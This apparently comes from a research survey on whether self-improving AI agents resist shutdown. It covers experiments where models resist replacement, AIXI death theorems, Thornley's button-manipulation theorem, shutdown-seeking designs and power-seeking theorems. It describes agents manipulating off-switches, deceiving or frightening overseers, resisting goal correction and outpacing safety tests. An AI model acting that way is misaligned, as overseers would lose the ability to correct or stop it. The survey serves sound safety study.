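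The rate depended on how the replacement was described as well as on its score. Migliarini and colleagues tested two versions of Qwen3-30B, one of which reasons at length before answering. Describing the new system as a fine-tuned version of the old one lowered the rate from 77 to 68 per cent in the ordinary version and from 33 to 17 per cent in the reasoning version. Calling it a competitor raised both rates by about 5 percentage points. Explicitly instructing the model to accept replacement lowered them to 32 and 3 per cent, so clearer instructions had a large effect here too.

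With real product names and published scores, Gemini 2.5 Pro endorsed its successor Gemini 3 Pro in 89 per cent of trials but Claude Sonnet 4.5 in only 27 per cent. Claude Sonnet 4.5 accepted almost any replacement, including some with lower scores. A low rate of self-preservation can therefore come from deference as well as from a sound comparison. (In theory, whether an agent should welcome a better replacement depends on whether the replacement would pursue the same goal.)

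None of these experiments measures how a model responds to its own rate of improvement. Migliarini and colleagues vary another system's lead, which the model would see as a single jump in that system's capability. Comparing older models with newer ones doesn't help either, because they differ in their level of capability, training and obedience, and none of them expects to improve during its task. In a direct test, experimenters would give the same model otherwise identical tasks, telling it in some that its working speed will stay constant and in others that it will double every hour. They would hold the amount of work and the chance of shutdown fixed. They would also give the model both an order it could refuse and a standing risk it could remove, because the finite-task calculation predicts that growth pushes refusal and risk removal in opposite directions.

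## Agents for which shutdown can be the better outcome

In every calculation so far, a running agent earned rewards of zero or more, and a switched-off agent earned zero. Staying on was therefore never worse than shutdown, apart from whatever the agent gave up to stay on. For an agent that expects negative rewards, zero is better, and its rate of self-improvement can determine whether it prefers to stay on.

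### How AIXI represents death

*Death and Suicide in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (Martin, Everitt and Hutter, 2016) studies this choice in a theoretical agent called AIXI. AIXI starts by giving every computable environment a weight of 2^(−K), where K is the length of the shortest program that describes the environment, so simpler environments get more weight. At each step it takes the action with the highest expected discounted reward, receives a percept (an observation and a reward), and shifts weight towards the environments that predicted the percept best. No computer could run AIXI, but its definition is precise enough to prove theorems about.

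The probabilities that AIXI gives to its possible next percepts can add up to less than 1, because some of the programs it considers run forever without producing another percept, and no algorithm can find and remove them all. Martin and colleagues interpret the missing probability as the agent's estimate of its chance of dying. Death here means that the agent receives no more percepts. It then can't act again, because it chooses each action in response to a percept. If the probabilities add up to 0.9, the agent gives a 0.1 probability to dying at this step.

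They prove that a reward-maximising agent treats this kind of death exactly like a permanent state with zero reward. Expected reward is a sum over possible percepts, so a future without percepts adds nothing to it. Saklakov had to assume that shutdown is worth zero, but AIXI behaves as if this were true even though nobody has assigned a value to death.

### Why the sign of the reward matters

Adding the same number to all of an agent's rewards normally makes no difference to its choices. It does here, because death stays at zero. Suppose an agent with γ = 0.9 earns 0.6 per step, so that staying on forever is worth 6. Subtract 1 from every reward, and staying on is worth −4, which is worse than death. If death also cost 1 per step, it would be worth −10 and the agent would still prefer to stay on. (This example is this reference's own.)

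Martin and colleagues prove two theorems about an agent that knows its environment. If its rewards are bounded and never negative, it won't take an action certain to kill it immediately, provided some alternative is worth more than zero. If its rewards are always negative, it takes such an action whenever it can. Shifting the reward range from between 0 and 1 to between −1 and 0 therefore changes death from the worst possible outcome to the best.

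The theorems cover certain death, but positive rewards can also make an agent avoid a risk of death. *Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence* gives an example in which an agent can safely earn 1 per step, or try for 2 with a 50 per cent chance of dying first. With γ = 0.5, always playing safe is worth 1 and always gambling is worth two-thirds. By this reference's own calculation, the two policies would be worth 2 and 0.8 if both rewards grew by 50 per cent per step, so growth makes the safe policy more attractive.

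The same paper argues that the missing probability can just as naturally be read as ignorance. On this reading, a program that produces no more percepts has stopped making predictions, and the missing probability could belong to any future. The usual formula for AIXI's expected reward fits this reading too, so it doesn't show that AIXI has a belief about its own death. A designer who gives AIXI some other utility function and keeps the death reading has to decide what a history that ends is worth, and zero is only one possible choice.

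### When improvement changes the sign

The theorem about negative rewards assumes that they stay negative, which an improving agent might not expect. Take an agent with γ = 0.9 that earns −1 at the first step, so that staying on forever is worth −10 without improvement. (All calculations in the rest of this section are this reference's own.)

The growth factor G from the earlier models multiplies the reward, so it can't change the reward's sign. At 5 per cent growth the losses would grow too, and staying on would be worth about −18. An improving agent would more plausibly lose less with each step. Suppose that its reward closes a fraction k of its remaining distance to zero per step. Staying on is then worth −5.3 at k = 0.1 and −3.6 at k = 0.2. Shutdown is better at every rate, because staying on is worth −1 even at k = 1, where all losses end after the first step.

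Now let the reward climb towards +1 instead. After t steps it is 1 − 2(1 − k)^t, and staying on forever is worth

V = 10 − 2/(1 − 0.9(1 − k)).

The last column of the table shows what the agent would gain by removing a shutdown risk of 10 per cent per step, before subtracting anything it gives up to do so.

| Fraction of the gap closed per step, k | Value of staying on forever | Steps until staying on beats stopping | Gain from removing the risk |
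|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −10 | never | −4.7 |
| 0.01 | −8.3 | 61 | −3.5 |
| 0.05 | −3.8 | 7 | −0.4 |
| 0.1 | −0.5 | 1 | 1.6 |
| 0.2 | 2.9 | 0 | 3.3 |
| 0.5 | 6.4 | 0 | 4.5 |

Staying on becomes better than stopping when the self-improvement rate k exceeds (1 − γ)/γ, which is about 0.11 for this agent. For a more patient agent with γ = 0.99, the threshold is only about 0.01. No rate is high enough for an agent with γ below 0.5, because such an agent gives too little weight to the good steps that come later.

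The rows for slow improvers show that an agent's preference can also reverse while it runs. At k = 0.05, the agent would choose to stop immediately if it could. If it can't stop during the first seven steps, it will prefer to keep running by the time it can.

At k = 0.1, the agent would rather stop now than stay on forever. But if it can't stop now, it would give up as much as 1.6 to remove the risk of a later shutdown, because its worst steps come first and a later shutdown would mostly remove good ones. Agents with k between about 0.06 and 0.11 have both preferences. An overseer who saw such an agent accept an immediate shutdown might wrongly conclude that it would also leave its off-switch alone.

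Martin and colleagues suggest that negative rewards could serve as a tripwire, because an agent that received them would shut itself down once it was competent enough to do so, instead of improving itself into a superintelligence. The table adds the condition that the agent must never expect its rewards to become positive. The tripwire works at every rate of improvement when rewards have a ceiling of zero, but a ceiling of +1 makes it fail for fast improvers, which are the agents it is meant to stop.

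Until it can end itself, the agent also has a reason to improve faster. If it loses 1 at every step, its future is worth −8.8 if it needs 20 steps to become competent enough to do so, and −4.1 if it needs only 5. Martin and colleagues call their proposal tentative. An agent that wants to destroy itself is a safety risk in its own right, and they consider it a significant design problem to give the agent a relatively safe way to do so.

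### What survival teaches an agent about its risk

The agents in the earlier models knew their shutdown risk, but AIXI has to estimate it. Martin and colleagues prove that, on the path AIXI actually takes, its estimate eventually falls to zero even if the true risk doesn't. Only the agent's own death could be evidence for a dangerous environment over an otherwise identical safe one, and the agent can never observe its own death. Each risky step it survives is evidence for the safe environment.

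Suppose an agent initially thinks it equally likely that its overseers have a 10 per cent chance of switching it off at every step or that they will never switch it off. Its estimate of the risk at the next step starts at 5 per cent. If it is still running after 10 steps, the estimate falls to 2.6 per cent, and after 50 steps to 0.05 per cent, even though the true risk may have been 10 per cent throughout.

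The incentive to resist shutdown weakens as an agent survives more steps, because the danger looks smaller. In Saklakov's model with γ = 0.9, an undecided agent would initially give up as much as 1.4 steps of reward to remove the risk. After surviving 13 steps, it would give up nothing, because the attempt would still use up a step and the risk now looks too small to justify that. An agent growing at 5 per cent per step would initially give up as much as 4.7 steps of reward, and this amount doesn't reach zero until step 23. Faster growth makes the incentive last longer because it raises the value of a secure future.

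The agent learns only about risks it has run. Martin and colleagues describe an agent that can stay where it is or jump off a cliff. It never jumps, so it never collects evidence that jumping is safe, and it may go on believing that jumping would kill it. Similarly, an agent that has always complied with its overseers could become confident that they won't switch off a compliant agent, but it would have learned nothing about what they do to one that resists.

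### When an agent acts on its preference

An agent that prefers one outcome doesn't necessarily do anything to bring it about. Thornley gives conditions under which it does. His agent has a shutdown button that humans might press at the next step. It can leave the button alone, try to prevent the press, which makes a press less likely, or try to cause the press, which makes it more likely. The attempt has no other effect on what happens later. The theorem is about lotteries, meaning sets of possible futures with a probability for each, and it has six conditions:

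- The agent's preference between two lotteries doesn't depend on which other options it has.
- It thinks at least one step ahead, predicting what it would do next and using this to judge its present actions.
- It doesn't care in itself whether it has tried to manipulate the button.
- If it is indifferent between two prospects, it doesn't mind when probability moves from one to the other.
- Its preferences are transitive: if it likes X at least as much as Y, and Y at least as much as Z, it likes X at least as much as Z.
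- It prefers X to Y exactly when it prefers a higher chance of getting X instead of Y.

Thornley proves that an agent meeting these conditions reliably tries to prevent the press if it prefers the lottery that follows when the button stays unpressed, and reliably tries to cause the press if it prefers the lottery that follows a press. In outline, the proof is that the three actions differ only in how they divide probability between the two lotteries, and the last condition means the agent wants as much probability as possible on the lottery it prefers.

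Even a slight preference for or against shutdown is enough to make an agent manipulate the button, because doing so carries no penalty in this setting. If rewards climb from −1 towards +1, an agent with k = 0.11 would try to get its button pressed and one with k = 0.12 would try to prevent this, although their futures are worth almost the same.

Thornley shows that agents are rarely indifferent between shutting down and continuing to run, which limits indifference as a solution. Suppose an agent always prefers discovering more facts to fewer, and can discover 0 to 5 facts in either a short run or a long one. That makes 36 pairs of one short run and one long run. If the agent either has a preference or is indifferent in every pair, and its preferences are transitive and don't depend on its other options, it can be indifferent in at most 6 of them. Improvement makes this indifference harder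 to maintain. If the agent is indifferent between discovering 3 facts in a short run and 3 in a long one, and then improves enough to discover 4 in the long one, it will prefer the long one.

An agent might instead have no preference between runs of different lengths, even if one is slightly improved. Thorstad discusses work by Carissa Cullen and colleagues (2026), who trained agents in simple grid games to choose randomly between the available run lengths and to collect as many coins as possible within each. The agents learned to do both almost perfectly. Thorstad objects that a longer run often allows an agent to do more good, and that there is no limit to how much performance an agent can lose by ignoring this.

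Faster improvement raises the loss from choosing at random. The chess machine could expect to win 100 games in one step, or 271 in three steps after discounting. If it chose between these by a coin toss, it would win about 86 fewer games on average than if it chose three steps. At the faster rate of g = 0.5, three steps are worth 417 games, and the coin toss would win it about 159 fewer on average.

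### Preferences that depend on a request

Thorstad also questions what Thornley's theorem implies about agents that people have asked to stop. His dog prefers eating something disgusting in the street to leaving it there, but drops it when told to, because the order changes the dog's preference. Similarly, an agent might prefer to stay on until someone asks it to shut down, and then prefer to shut down.

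Thorstad gives two reasons why a request could have this effect. One is that the request is evidence that continuing would do harm. This is compatible with Thornley's theorem, because an agent that comes to expect disaster from continuing prefers the lottery in which it shuts down and will try to bring about its shutdown.

A faster-growing agent can need stronger evidence of disaster before it should accept a shutdown request, because it gives up a more valuable future by stopping. Suppose that γ = 0.9 and that a disaster would be as bad for the agent as losing 1,000 steps of reward at the present level. Without growth, the agent should stop if, after receiving the request, it puts the probability of disaster at 1 per cent or more. This threshold rises to 1.8 per cent at 5 per cent growth and to 9 per cent at 10 per cent growth. If growth also makes the possible disaster proportionally worse,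 the threshold need not rise.

The other reason is respect for human wishes. This breaks a condition of the theorem, because an agent that cares about those wishes is unlikely to be indifferent to whether it manipulated the button after someone asked it to shut down. Thorstad thinks this requires much less than perfect alignment. People may well fail to build agents that always do what they want, but it doesn't follow that these agents would cause a catastrophe after an emphatic warning. Anyone who expects that outcome needs a separate argument that the agents would care very little about human preferences.

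I find this persuasive for an agent that has received a request, but it offers less protection against one that acts before anybody asks. Thornley points out that an agent can influence a button in many ways, including misleading arguments, promises, threats, a decoy button and help from other agents. Trainers can penalise the methods they think of, but the agent may learn to avoid those methods rather than manipulation in general. An agent that keeps improving will probably find methods that its trainers didn't consider.

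### Agents built to seek shutdown

Goldstein and Robinson (2024), in *Shutdown-seeking AI*, propose giving an AI shutdown as its only final goal. Its designers put obstacles in the way and remove them when it has done useful work, so an AI that can't get past them has a reason to do the work. They also choose obstacles that any dangerous ability, such as hacking, would overcome, so an AI that became dangerous would use its new ability to shut itself down.

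Goldstein and Robinson argue that shutdown is easier to define and reward as a goal than human flourishing. It also avoids the broomstick's problem of never being certain that it has finished, because an AI that has shut down can't go on checking. A system with little capability does useful work to get itself shut down, while a very capable one may shut itself down immediately. Goldstein and Robinson accept that this would make the capable system useless, but they consider immediate shutdown a safe way to discover that the obstacles to shutdown were too weak.

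Their main reservation is that the AI might manipulate people into switching it off by deceiving, annoying or frightening them. They suggest making shutdown slower for an AI that misbehaves, so that doing the work is the quicker route to shutdown. Training could also produce the wrong goal. An AI that learned to value pressing the button, instead of the shutdown that follows, would have a reason to disable the button's effect so it could keep pressing. One that wanted only a temporary shutdown might first build defences to protect itself while it was off. The proposal doesn't address an AI that hides its real goal during testing or later changes its goal. An AI that wants to be shut down may also resist attempts to remove that wish.

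Conitzer (2026), in *Shutdown Safety Valves for Advanced AI*, considers a version in which the AI's primary goal is to shut down quickly and without disturbing the world, and its secondary goal is to be helpful if it can't. This ranking matters for an agent that improves. Suppose instead that shutdown were worth a fixed 50 units and the secondary task earned 1 unit per step at first, with γ = 0.9. Without growth, continuing is worth 10 units, so the agent shuts down as soon as it can. At 5 per cent growth, continuing is worth 18 units at first but more than 50 from step 21 onwards, so an agent that can't shut itself down until then will choose to continue. Growth can therefore overtake a fixed reward for shutdown, just as it overtook Saklakov's fixed penalty for resisting it. Giving shutdown absolute priority prevents this, but Conitzer warns that other instructions or training might still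 lead an AI to finish its secondary task first.

Conitzer also works out what a proof of safety would need. For every dangerous level of capability, there must be a lower level at which the AI can already reach its off-switch. Developers must finish testing a system between the two levels before they try a more powerful one. That system must shut itself down immediately, and the developers must then stop building stronger ones. If these conditions hold, nobody creates a dangerous system.

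Faster improvement makes this agent better able to do what its designers want, but gives them less time to find out whether it will. If an AI can reach its off-switch at a capability of 50 and becomes dangerous at 100, its capability must not more than double between tests if at least one test is to fall between those levels. At 5 per cent growth between tests, at least 14 fall between them. At 50 per cent, there may be only one. At 150 per cent, a system could score 45 on one test and 112 on the next, becoming dangerous without ever having had the chance to shut itself down.

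Conitzer calls these assumptions strong, and is particularly doubtful about how people would behave. After a shutdown, developers might make the off-switch harder to reach and restart the system, repeating this until the system was dangerous. If a powerful system ran for years without reaching the off-switch, people might come to depend on it and then lose it suddenly. He recommends the design only as an addition to other safety methods.

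## Agents with randomly drawn goals

Every agent discussed so far had a particular goal, such as winning chess games or finishing a task. The best-known theorems about survival don't assume a particular goal. They concern how many possible goals would make an agent avoid shutdown, so they are relevant to whether self-improvement makes more agents resist it.

### How the theorems count goals

*Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power* (Turner, Smith and colleagues, 2019) starts from a Markov decision process without rewards, leaving only states and the moves between them. A goal assigns a reward to every state. In the paper's main example, the agent can go left, go right or enter a shutdown state that it can never leave.

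They define the power of a state s as the agent's average ability to achieve goals from there:

power(s) = (1 − γ)/γ × average of [V(s) − R(s)].

V(s) is the highest value the agent can achieve from s under one goal, and the average is over many goals. Subtracting R(s), the reward of s itself, leaves only what the agent can still influence, and the factor in front converts the total into reward per step. Suppose each state's reward is drawn independently and uniformly between 0 and 1. The shutdown state then has a power of 1/2, because the agent can only stay there and receive its reward, which averages 1/2. If the agent can instead choose between two states to stay in forever, the state it chooses from has a power of 2/3, the average of the higher of two such rewards.

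These figures depend on how the goals are drawn. If every goal rewarded only shutdown, the shutdown state would have the most power. Turner and colleagues therefore compare each goal with the goals produced by rearranging its rewards among the outcomes. With three final outcomes, one of them shutdown, and rewards of 1, 2 and 3, there are six ways to assign the rewards. Shutdown gets the highest reward in two of them, so the other four favour staying on. In the theorems, "most" goals favour one action over another if, for every list of rewards, at least as many rearrangements favour the first action as the second.

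The proof requires a symmetry in the environment. It must be possible to swap some pairs of states so that the set of futures open to the agent after one action becomes part of the larger set open to it after the other. For every goal that favours the smaller set, swapping the rewards of those states then gives a goal that favours the larger set.

If the copy is exact, the result holds for every discount factor, but exact copies are rare because the two sets have to match step by step. To cover shutdown more generally, Turner and colleagues set the discount factor γ to 1 and let the agent maximise its average reward over an endless future. The agent's choices then matter only through where it ends up, and they prove that, for any given state, most goals favour ending up somewhere else. This applies to every state, even standing in the middle of a room, but an agent can pass through the middle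 of a room on its way elsewhere. Because it can't leave shutdown, it has to avoid entering that state to end up anywhere else. In Pac-Man, for example, most goals favour keeping the player alive, although most have nothing to do with the game's score.

At the other extreme, an agent with γ = 0 considers only the reward in its next state. If it can go left, go right or shut down, and the rewards are independent draws, shutdown is best for a third of goals, regardless of how many options going left or right would open up later. The theorems show that an action which gains power at γ = 1 also does so when γ is close enough to 1, but they don't give a general threshold.

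The agent's abilities stay fixed throughout, because the map doesn't change and the agent already knows the best route through it. An appendix relaxes the assumption that it knows the route, using an agent that begins by acting at random, then learns to reach three of five final outcomes, and later all five. With rewards drawn as before, its power rises from 1/2 to 3/4 to 5/6. The position that gives it the most power also changes. In the middle stage, it has more power on a branch with two outcomes, both of which it can reach, than on a branch with three outcomes, only one of which it can reach.

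### Improvement as a growing number of outcomes

This suggests a simple way to put self-improvement into the theorems. Let N be the number of final outcomes that an agent can reach if it stays on, and let improvement increase N. Shutdown is one further outcome, and all N + 1 rewards are independent random numbers between 0 and 1. The agent stays in its chosen outcome forever, and for now γ = 1. (All calculations with this options model are this reference's own.)

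Each of the N + 1 outcomes is equally likely to be the best, so survival is optimal for N/(N + 1) of goals. The best of N + 1 draws averages (N + 1)/(N + 2), while shutdown averages 1/2. Averaged over goals, an agent that is free to choose therefore gains

(N + 1)/(N + 2) − 1/2

compared with one that has to accept shutdown.

These figures assume, as Thornley's theorem does, that the agent gives up no reward by interfering with the off-switch. If staying on means giving up an amount x of reward, the share of goals that favour staying on falls to 1 − x − (1 − x^(N+1))/(N + 1).

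| Outcomes N | Goals that favour survival | Average gain | Goals worth giving up 0.5 for | Goals worth giving up 0.8 for |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 0.17 | 13% | 2% |
| 3 | 75% | 0.30 | 27% | 5% |
| 6 | 86% | 0.375 | 36% | 9% |
| 100 | 99% | 0.49 | 49% | 19% |
| No limit | 100% | 0.50 | 50% | 20% |

Every column rises with N and then levels off. Going from 3 to 100 outcomes raises the share of goals that favour survival by about a third, but more than triples the share for which an agent would give up 0.8 to survive. Turner's doctoral dissertation, *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022), proves a more general result of this kind. As the power at stake increases, a greater proportion of the possible settings of a decision-making procedure lead to power-seeking, even if the procedure doesn't always find the best action.

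When N = 1, half of all goals favour shutdown, because the reward for shutdown is drawn at random like any other reward, not fixed at zero. For instance, an agent that wanted to use as little electricity as possible might rate its own shutdown highly.

The two measures level off for different reasons. The share of goals is N/(N + 1) for any continuous distribution of rewards, because it depends only on each outcome being equally likely to be the best. The average gain levels off because no reward can exceed 1. If the rewards followed an exponential distribution with mean 1, which has no upper limit, the average gains for N = 3, 6 and 100 would be 1.1, 1.6 and 4.2. Each doubling of N would eventually add about 0.7, so an agent that kept doubling its options would have steadily more to lose, like the agent with logarithmic utility.

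The rate of improvement affects only how soon the options arrive. If N starts at 3, it reaches 100 after 72 steps at 5 per cent growth per step, and after 9 steps at 50 per cent. A perfectly patient agent that foresees this growth already counts every outcome it will ever reach, so its preference today is the same at either rate.

An impatient agent gives less weight to later outcomes. Suppose it can reach three outcomes now and three more after a delay, and gets no reward until it settles on one. With γ = 0.9, the later outcomes raise the share of goals that favour survival from 75 to 82 per cent if they become available after one step, but only to 76 per cent after five steps and 75.2 per cent after ten. With γ = 0.99, they still raise it to 82 per cent after ten steps.

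A delay can also make self-improvement unattractive. Turner and colleagues give an example in which one route leads to three final outcomes and a more direct route leads to two of the same three. The first gives the agent more power (3/4 against 2/3), but the second is optimal for two-thirds of goals, because their best outcome is one of the two it reaches sooner. If the longer route stands for a round of self-improvement, most agents in this example would skip it.

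### Resources that widen what an agent can do

Turner and colleagues hold the agent's abilities fixed and vary its goal. Benson-Tilsen and Soares do the reverse, using a model in which the agent's resources determine which actions it can take. The model divides the universe into separate regions, and the agent's utility is the sum of the values it assigns to their final states. In each region, the agent can take actions that consume or produce resources.

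They argue that extra resources never hurt an agent, because it can leave them unused. They prove that an agent indifferent to a region will take resources from it in every optimal plan, provided that the agent gains at least as many resources as it uses in taking them, and that they allow a better result elsewhere than it could achieve with no outside resources. An agent that cares somewhat about the region will still take them if the improvement elsewhere is larger than the most it could lose in the region. Because that maximum loss is fixed, an agent that learns to do more with the same resources may eventually gain more than it could lose, just as growth overtook the fixed penalty in Saklakov's model.

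In one example, each region is a row of bits, and the agent wants as many ones as possible in the regions it cares about. It can burn a bit to gain a unit of energy, or spend a unit to turn a zero into a one. If it doesn't care about one region and there are enough zeros in the others, it burns every bit in that region, or all but one.

Benson-Tilsen and Soares admit that self-preservation and improvements in intelligence fit awkwardly into this model, because the agent stands outside the universe it acts on. They sketch a crude version in which death means that the agent's actions no longer have any effect, and more computing power lets an agent that used to act once every hundred turns act more often. Suppose that such an agent has all the energy it needs, 1,000 turns left and 50 zeros to change to ones, one at a time. If it acts every hundred turns, it would lose 10 ones by dying at the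 start. If it acts every ten turns, it has more to lose at first, 50 ones, but after 500 turns it has nothing left to change and, like the finite-task agent, no reason to preserve itself. (These figures are this report's own.)

### Whether survival brings control

The philosopher J. Dmitri Gallow also studies an agent with randomly selected desires but finds much weaker tendencies. In *Instrumental Divergence*, he argues that such an agent, if rational, is biased towards leaving less to chance, preserving its desires and having more choices later. He finds no bias towards survival. *The Veto Variable* (2026) quotes his conclusion that survival-promoting choices deserve no "better than even odds".

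In the options model, a randomly drawn goal is much more likely to favour survival than shutdown because a surviving agent gets the outcome it likes best. If chance picks one of the N outcomes instead, surviving is worth the average of N randomly drawn rewards, which is as likely to be below the reward for shutdown as above it. Exactly half of all goals then favour survival, however many outcomes there are.

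Most agents would be somewhere in between. If an agent gets its preferred outcome with probability c and a random one otherwise, the share of goals that favour survival is

cN/(N + 1) + (1 − c)/2.

An agent with 100 possible outcomes but only 10 per cent control over what happens prefers to survive under 55 per cent of randomly drawn goals. With three outcomes and 90 per cent control, the figure is about 73 per cent. Self-improvement therefore strengthens the case for survival much more if it gives the agent control over what happens than if it only adds possible outcomes.

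Gallow's bias against chance can even count against survival. Suppose the agent can choose between shutdown, another certain outcome, and a future determined almost entirely by chance. That future is worth close to 1/2 under nearly every goal, so it is the best option only when both certain outcomes are worth less than 1/2. This happens for a quarter of goals, whereas three equally attractive options would each be best for a third.

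In replies to readers of a draft, Gallow said that an early choice that allows more choices later belongs to more of the agent's possible plans, which favours it, but that those plans are less predictable, which counts against it. He said he had no idea which effect would be stronger in a given case. The disagreement with Turner and colleagues is therefore more about how reliably a surviving agent can steer towards the outcome it wants than about random goals. In their shutdown result, the agent knows the whole environment and has unlimited time to reach its preferred outcome.

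Gallow also assumes that we can't infer how much an agent likes one possible world from how much it likes another. This is implausible for worlds that are nearly alike, since an agent that wants paperclips will value two worlds with the same number of paperclips equally. He has invited critics to say which probability distribution over desires they would use instead.

### Which outcomes count as different

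The options model has the same weakness, because N depends on how finely one divides the outcomes. *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, by Thorstad, turns this into an objection to the theorems. He imagines that designers replace the single shutdown state with Dreamland, a large network of harmless states where the agent does things like count sheep. The agent can move freely within Dreamland but never leave. If the network is large enough, it contains a copy of everything the agent could do elsewhere, and the theorems imply that most goals favour entering it.

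In the options model, if Dreamland has D states in which the agent can stay, N/(N + D) of goals favour staying out. For N = 6, this share falls from 86 per cent with a single shutdown state to 50 per cent with six states and 9 per cent with sixty. If the agent then improved until N was 600, the share would rise back to 91 per cent, so to keep it low, designers would have to enlarge Dreamland as fast as N grew.

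Thorstad thinks a defender of the theorems can respond in two ways. The first is to accept that most agents would enter Dreamland, which would provide an easy way to make AI systems harmless. The second is to say that an intelligent agent would see that all the states in Dreamland are much the same and value them accordingly. Thorstad is sympathetic to the second response, but it means that the number of states isn't a good guide to what agents will do, and the argument that agents avoid shutdown relied on that number.

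The second response also affects how to count improvement, because only outcomes that the agent values separately increase the share of goals that favour survival. If an agent's 100 possible outcomes fall into five groups, and it values everything within a group equally, then N is 5 and 83 per cent of goals favour survival instead of 99. Improvement that lets an agent build its factories in more places adds nothing to N if the agent doesn't care where they are.

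Thorstad's other main objection is that we can't learn what an agent will do by rearranging its rewards. For example, he would rather help an old lady across the street than rob her. If we add other crimes he could commit against her, such as blackmail and murder, most rearrangements of his values would favour a crime. But he doesn't avoid crime by luck, so a longer list of crimes wouldn't make him more likely to commit one. Similarly, training an AI to accept shutdown may reliably give it that preference, however many other preferences are conceivable.

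The assumption that goals are random matters more for an agent that improves than for one that doesn't, because improvement brings outcomes that its designers never tested. Suppose that an agent's reward for shutdown is 0.9, and its rewards for the three outcomes it can reach are lower. If the rewards for new outcomes are drawn independently and uniformly from 0 to 1, the chance that at least one exceeds 0.9 is 27 per cent with three new outcomes and 99.996 per cent with 97. Thorstad would deny that the rewards are random. He argues that language models already understand morality well, and that a system trained in many situations is less likely to form strange goals in new ones. If he is right, an agent could still prefer shutdown after improving a great deal.

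Turner and colleagues acknowledge part of this. They write that real goals aren't arbitrary, because designers usually try to specify a good reward function, but that finding one that doesn't favour dangerous behaviour may still be hard.

### What follows from not knowing the goal

In *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, Tarsney (2025) replies to Gallow and to an earlier version of Thorstad's paper, *What power seeking theorems do not show*. He assumes as little as he can about the agent's goal, namely that every rearrangement of utilities among outcomes is equally likely, that no range of utilities has zero probability, and that the agent isn't indifferent between all outcomes. Unlike the options model, his model doesn't require the utilities to be independent or all values to be equally likely. His agents care only about the final outcome, so he also drops discounting and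 per-step rewards.

Tarsney measures an agent's power by the set of lotteries over outcomes that it can bring about. If one position offers every lottery that another does and at least one more, an agent with a random goal is more likely to choose it. With some idealisation, survival is such a position when compared with destruction. An agent can do nothing after it is destroyed, so only one lottery is left. If it survives, it can get the same lottery by doing nothing, and it usually has other options.

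His result can be even stronger. If an agent dies, what happens next is left to chance, whereas by surviving it can usually shift the probabilities at least slightly towards the outcomes it prefers. If it can shift them in every direction, survival is strictly better for practically every possible goal. Improvement can then only increase how much an agent would give up to survive, because nearly all goals already favour survival.

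Tarsney's agents favour survival more often than Gallow's because they can always reproduce the effects of their own death by surviving and doing nothing. It is less clear that an AI could do this if its owners want to switch it off. They might replace it with a better system, and the AI couldn't bring about that result by staying on and doing nothing. Shutdown would then be a separate outcome, as in the options model, and some goals would favour it.

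Tarsney also proves that no complete ranking of positions by power can predict what agents with random goals will choose. Suppose an agent has two options and there are four possible outcomes. The first option lets it rule out one outcome of its choice, leaving the other three equally likely. The second lets it make one outcome of its choice three times as likely as each of the others. An agent that only wants to avoid one outcome prefers the first option, while an agent that only wants to reach one outcome prefers the second. If utilities are independent and uniformly distributed, exactly half of agents prefer each option (this reference's own calculation). So when an upgrade replaces some abilities with others instead of adding to them, someone who doesn't know the agent's goal can't always tell whether it would want the upgrade.

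This problem disappears for an agent that could gain absolute power, the ability to bring about any outcome with certainty. Whatever its goal, the agent would do at least as well with absolute power as in any other position, and near-absolute power is almost as attractive. Tarsney concludes that his results are more predictive for an AI with a good chance of gaining such power than for one in a world where many powerful actors constrain each other. An aversion to seeking power could still hold an agent back, but without knowing anything about the agent, we would have no more reason to expect an aversion than an attraction.

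He leaves to future work the calculation he considers most interesting, which is how likely an agent is to seek power if it has a limited chance of success and loses heavily if it fails. The options model can be used to calculate this for survival. Suppose that an attempt to avoid shutdown succeeds with probability s, and that failure leaves the agent with the worst possible outcome, worth 0. The attempt is then worthwhile for sN/(N + 1) of goals. With six outcomes, this is 9 per cent of goals if the chance of success is 10 per cent, and 43 per cent if it is 50 per cent. Increasing the number of outcomes to 100 adds only about one percentage point to the first figure. If failure leads only to the shutdown that the agent would otherwise have accepted, it has nothing to lose by trying, and the share is N/(N + 1) whatever its chance of success.

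## Improved successors and goals that may change

In all the models so far, an agent keeps its goal when it improves, but rewriting an agent could change its goal. If the chess machine installs an upgrade that doubles its capability but makes it care only about draughts, it will win no more chess games than if its owners had switched it off. An agent's potential gain from improving therefore depends on its goal fidelity, q, the probability that an improved version still pursues the original goal. The improved version is called the agent's successor, whether the agent rewrote its own code or built a separate system.

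### Which agents protect their goals

Omohundro argued that an agent will want to keep its goal, because future versions that share the goal are more likely to achieve it. *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents* (Everitt, Filan and colleagues, 2016) proves that this is true of only some utility maximisers.

In Everitt and colleagues' model, every action has two parts. One affects the world, and the other sets the agent's utility function or its policy (the rule it uses to choose actions) for the next step. The agent can make any change at any time. Utility at each step lies between 0 and 1, and they judge the agent's performance by its original utility function.

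A hedonistic agent judges each future step by the utility function it will have at that step. Its best plan is to install a function that always returns 1, which gives it the highest possible total, 1/(1 − γ). In one example, a chess program finds a bug in its text interface that lets it do this, and it then has no reason to play well.

An ignorant agent judges the future by its present utility function, but it predicts the future as if it would keep following its present policy however it modified itself. It therefore rates two plans equally if they differ only in how they modify the agent, so it may wreck its own circuitry without predicting any loss of utility.

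A realistic agent also uses its present utility function, but it predicts what the modified version would do. It predicts that a version satisfied with every position would win fewer games. Everitt and colleagues prove that if such an agent starts with an optimal policy, every policy it later adopts will also choose actions that are optimal by the original utility function. The agent can still improve, for instance by installing faster code that makes the same choices. To protect its goal, an agent must therefore predict the effects of changing itself and judge them by what it wants now.

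These agents also have different reasons to stay switched on. A hedonistic agent that has rewritten itself may care only about surviving to keep its maximum utility, although Everitt and colleagues note that it may equally not mind being switched off. If it does care about surviving, its rate of improvement makes no difference because its utility cannot rise further, so it has the same incentive as Saklakov's agent without growth.

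A realistic agent resists correction. If its designers gave it the wrong goal and want to replace that goal, the agent will judge the new goal by the old one. An agent that improves itself faster has more reason to block the correction, because it has a more valuable future to lose.

Even a realistic agent may change its own goal if others can see the change. In *An AGI Modifying Its Utility Function in Violation of the Orthogonality Thesis*, Miller, Yampolskiy and Häggström (2020) imagine a paperclip maximiser that expects its programmers to switch it off. A promise to respect their wishes would not convince them, because they would know that it had no reason to keep the promise once it was safe. So it rewrites its utility function to give their wishes equal weight with paperclips and makes the new function easy for them to read. This serves its old goal, because an AI that stays on and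 cares partly about paperclips will make more of them than one that is switched off.

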